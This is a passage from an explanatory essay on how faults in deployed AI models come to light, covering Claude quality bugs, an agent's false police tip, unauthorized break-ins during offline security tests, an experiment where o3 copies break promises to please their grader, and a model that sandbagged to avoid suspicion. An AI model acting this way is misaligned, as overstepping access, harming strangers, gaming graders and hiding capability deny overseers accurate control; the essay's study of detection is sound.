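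In its postmortem, quoted by Willison (2025), Anthropic wrote that its evaluations "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting", partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. A test that checks only the final answer can pass a model that makes mistakes along the way, though a user watching it work may notice them. Privacy rules also slowed the investigation. Anthropic restricts when its engineers can read conversations, especially ones that users haven't submitted as feedback, so the engineers often couldn't see the bad answers they were looking for.

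The complaints were also confusing because the bugs affected different models at different times, and Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of hardware. At first the reports looked like the usual variation in quality. Individual users would also have struggled to detect the bugs from their own answers. Suppose 5% of Claude's answers are normally poor and a bug raises this to 6%. Someone who asks 200 questions will get about 12 poor answers instead of 10, but that number typically varies by about three by chance. Across 100,000 answers, the bug adds about 1,000 poor ones, while the chance variation is only about 70. A developer can therefore easily detect such a change if it has a reliable way to recognize a poor answer.

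Much the same thing happened the following spring with Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers. In Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company traced the complaints to three changes:

- On 4 March it reduced how much the model reasoned by default, to make it faster. It reversed this after 34 days because users preferred better answers.
- On 26 March it introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning, so that Claude seemed forgetful. It took 15 days to fix.
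- On 16 April it told the model to keep its messages short. Together with other changes to the prompt, this made its code worse, and Anthropic removed the instruction after four days.

Anthropic again did not reproduce the problems at first, either in its tests or in its own use of the product. The memory bug had also passed several code reviews. A senior AI executive at AMD called Claude Code "unusable for complex engineering tasks". Some users told Fortune (2026) or wrote online that they had canceled their subscriptions or felt "gaslit" by the company's response. Anthropic eventually credited its users with making the fixes possible, especially those who had sent feedback or posted "specific, reproducible examples online".

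Reproducible examples also helped in April 2025, but a programmer who finds that Claude has become a bit more forgetful can't produce one as easily. That probably explains much of why HH lasted days and these faults lasted weeks, although Anthropic's users were just as annoyed.

### A false tip to the police

In all these cases, someone was reading the model's replies. AI agents also act when no user is watching, and then the only people who encounter the results may be strangers.

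At about 11:30 p.m. on 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a real unsolved killing. Anthropic was running an automated test in which the model invented tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carried them out, and one of the pages belonged to the department's site for tips about open homicide cases. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the message, in which the model claimed to recall "seeing someone matching the description" near a street named on the page, although the page contained no description of the killer.

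Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not forbidden it to fill in forms.

The site recorded the tip, but the email announcing it went to spam, so the tip never reached an investigator. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its own test logs on 28 September, 72 days later. The company told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026), and published its account two days later. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

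Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes this and similar cases as having had "minimal real-world impact". That seems right for the tip, but largely because of a spam filter. A detective who had read it might have spent time looking for a witness who didn't exist, and would have had little reason to suspect an AI model, since people send the police false tips too.

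The evidence was in Anthropic's logs, so better monitoring could have found it sooner. But log searches can miss incidents too, as the company had learned that summer. Claude models had broken into other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests that were supposed to have no internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three such incidents. In August, it found a fourth, dating from January, in a set of transcripts it had overlooked.

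Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The review found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. The company published that result on 9 September, 19 days before it found the police tip. The tip's transcript may not have been among the 481 million, or it may have been included but rated less serious than a break-in. Anthropic's accounts don't make clear which. Either way, the search didn't lead the company to warn the police in early September.

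### Models that side with their grader

Some faults wouldn't show even in a complete record of what a model did. A model might write good code because the user wants it, or because it expects a reward from a *grader*, here the automated process that scores its work. As long as the grader rewards what the user wants, both motives produce the same code.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to tell them apart. The researchers, from OpenAI and the testing organization Apollo Research, took copies of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 saved at several points in one reinforcement learning run. They changed what each copy believed about its grader and watched whether its behavior changed too.

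To do this, they trained the copies further on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers. In one version, the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other, these preferences were swapped. The two had to disagree because a model that learns only what the grader rewards may infer that everyone else wants the same thing. The researchers didn't simply state the grader's preference in the prompt because a capable model might recognize that as a test.

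Each copy then got a programming task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool. It could keep the promise or finish the task, but not both. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

| Copy of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
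| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late copy's behavior depended far more than the early copy's on what it believed the grader rewarded. When it believed the grader rewarded honesty, it broke its promise less often than the early copy did, so a tester who measured only that condition would have judged the late copy more honest.

The researchers found the same pattern in a test where the model could falsify regulatory reports. They also tested harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, across 14 sets of tasks. During training, the copies increasingly favored the grader's preferences over those of users or OpenAI's leadership, but their choices changed little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader. That makes it less likely that the later copies had just become better at remembering the documents.

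This is good evidence about one training run but weaker evidence about the models people use, since these copies had no safety training and the tasks were mostly short. The extra training on documents might also have changed the copies in ways the researchers didn't intend. And the researchers had to adjust their method a good deal before it worked reliably, so a developer who tried it on a new model and found nothing could still have missed something.

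HH had also learned to please its graders. But some of its scores came from users' clicks, so its attempts to please showed in the replies those users read. Users don't see an automated code grader, and a model that aims to satisfy one may do exactly what they ask until their request conflicts with what the grader rewards.

### How the cases compare

The table applies the five conditions to these cases and to the delusions that ChatGPT encouraged in some users during 2025. "Recognizable" means users had something to compare the fault with.

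| Case | Visible to users | Recognizable | Annoying | Public complaints | Reversible | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH's flattery, April 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Many | Yes, in about a day | Users, within two days |
| Goblins, 2025–26 | Yes | Over many replies | Slightly | Some | Partly | Users and staff; cause found after about four months |
| Claude's bugs, August–September 2025 | Yes | Roughly | Yes | Many | Yes, once found | Users; causes announced after 38 days |
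| Claude Code, March–April 2026 | Yes | Roughly | Yes | Many | Yes, once found | Users; fixes took 4 to 34 days |
| Encouraged delusions, 2025 | Yes | Rarely | Rarely at the time | Few | Only for the future | Mostly reporters and lawsuits, after months |
| False police tip, July 2026 | No | No | No | None | Tip already sent | Anthropic's logs, after 72 days |
| Siding with the grader, 2026 | No | No | No | None | Unclear | An experiment |

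HH is the only case that fully meets every condition, and it ended fastest. The delusions are the most worrying visible fault, because the people affected could read every word and still rarely complained.

Seven cases can't show how common each kind of failure is. They also leave out faults that nobody has discovered, which probably meet fewer of the conditions than the faults in the table do.

The conditions describe detection by the public, but other people can sometimes catch failures too. OpenAI's employees spotted the goblins in GPT-5.5 before customers had the model, and a stranger affected by an AI agent might one day recognize its work and report it. These reports help only if someone at the company takes them seriously, which OpenAI's leaders did not do when testers found HH slightly off.

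### Two readings of April

One could see the April episode as a success. OpenAI released an update, and within a weekend a few thousand irritated users found, for free, a fault that all its tests had missed. The company replaced the model within days. Afterward it built the sycophancy tests it had lacked, and its next default model flattered people much less. On this view, OpenAI learned more from those five days than it would have from months of internal debate, and a longer review would mostly have repeated tests the update had already passed.

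Delaying updates also harms users, which is easy to overlook because people rarely complain about improvements they haven't received. Suppose a developer makes 50 updates, 49 good and one bad, and users need five days to get rid of the bad one. If the developer instead held back every update for two weeks of extra testing that was certain to catch the bad one, users would lose 49 × 14 = 686 days of good updates to avoid five days of a bad one. That is worthwhile only if a day of the bad update does more than about 137 times as much harm as a day of a typical good update does good. An update that makes a chatbot praise silly business plans too warmly may well do less harm than that.

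The opposing reading is that OpenAI was lucky that its model's fault was so easy to notice. HH flattered everybody, including people who were testing it, and often in ridiculous language. A model that flattered only those who wouldn't object might still be in use. The small model that Williams and colleagues trained on simulated users learned to be selective in much this way. Relying on complaints could make this worse over time, because if developers remove the faults people complain about, the remaining faults will increasingly be ones people don't see.

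A capable system with something to hide would be even harder to catch, because it could recognize a test and behave well until it ended. There are early signs of this. Højmark and colleagues cite an episode from Anthropic's testing of Claude Mythos Preview, in which the model gained unauthorized access to the correct answers and then deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". In a simpler version of their own experiment, which stated the preferences in the prompt, they also observed models that recognized the test and chose the answer they thought the evaluators wanted. Such a system might also be hard to withdraw, because by the time anyone noticed the problem, it could have acted on other computers or helped to train its successor, and a rollback would not undo that.

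The cases support the claim that users find faults that tests miss. They did so with HH and twice with Claude, and their complaints also started the search that uncovered the goblins. A developer would be wrong to stop listening to its users because it had good tests.

These cases give much less support to the claim that repair is quick. Once OpenAI and Anthropic knew what to change, they usually needed a few days at most, but finding out took weeks or months in every case except April. The calculation about delay depends heavily on how long users live with a bad update. If that is 128 days, as it was with GG, the 137 in the example falls to about 5. If the extra check also takes one day rather than two weeks, the figure falls to 0.4, so the check would be worthwhile even if a day with a bad update did less harm than a day with a good one did good.

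A one-day check is realistic. Comparing about 200 replies from each version would probably have exposed HH. Anthropic's instruction to keep messages short passed several weeks of internal testing, but when the company later ran a broader set of tests, one showed a 3% drop in performance, and it removed the instruction immediately. The right test is easier to pick after users have complained, but Anthropic has since decided to run a broad set of tests on every change to Claude Code's system prompt, so it evidently considers the extra work acceptable. The argument against heavy process is about long, general delays and hardly applies to short, specific checks.

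The opposing reading is right that the April failure was unusually easy to notice. Even without a scheming model, a fault can stay hidden simply because nobody is looking where it happens. The police tip escaped notice for ten weeks without any sign that Claude was trying to conceal it.

It is less clear whether a model would hide a fault on purpose. The Mythos episode shows that a model can do so within a single task, though Anthropic found out. The o3 experiment shows that training can make a model's honesty depend on what it thinks the grader wants, which is a reason to distrust good test results. It doesn't show a model with a lasting plan. None of these cases involves a model that resisted being withdrawn. Anthropic could switch off live internet access for all its internal evaluations when it chose to, and OpenAI could retire a personality. The nearest thing to an irreversible fault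 so far is the goblins, which outlasted the personality that produced them and reappeared in the next model.
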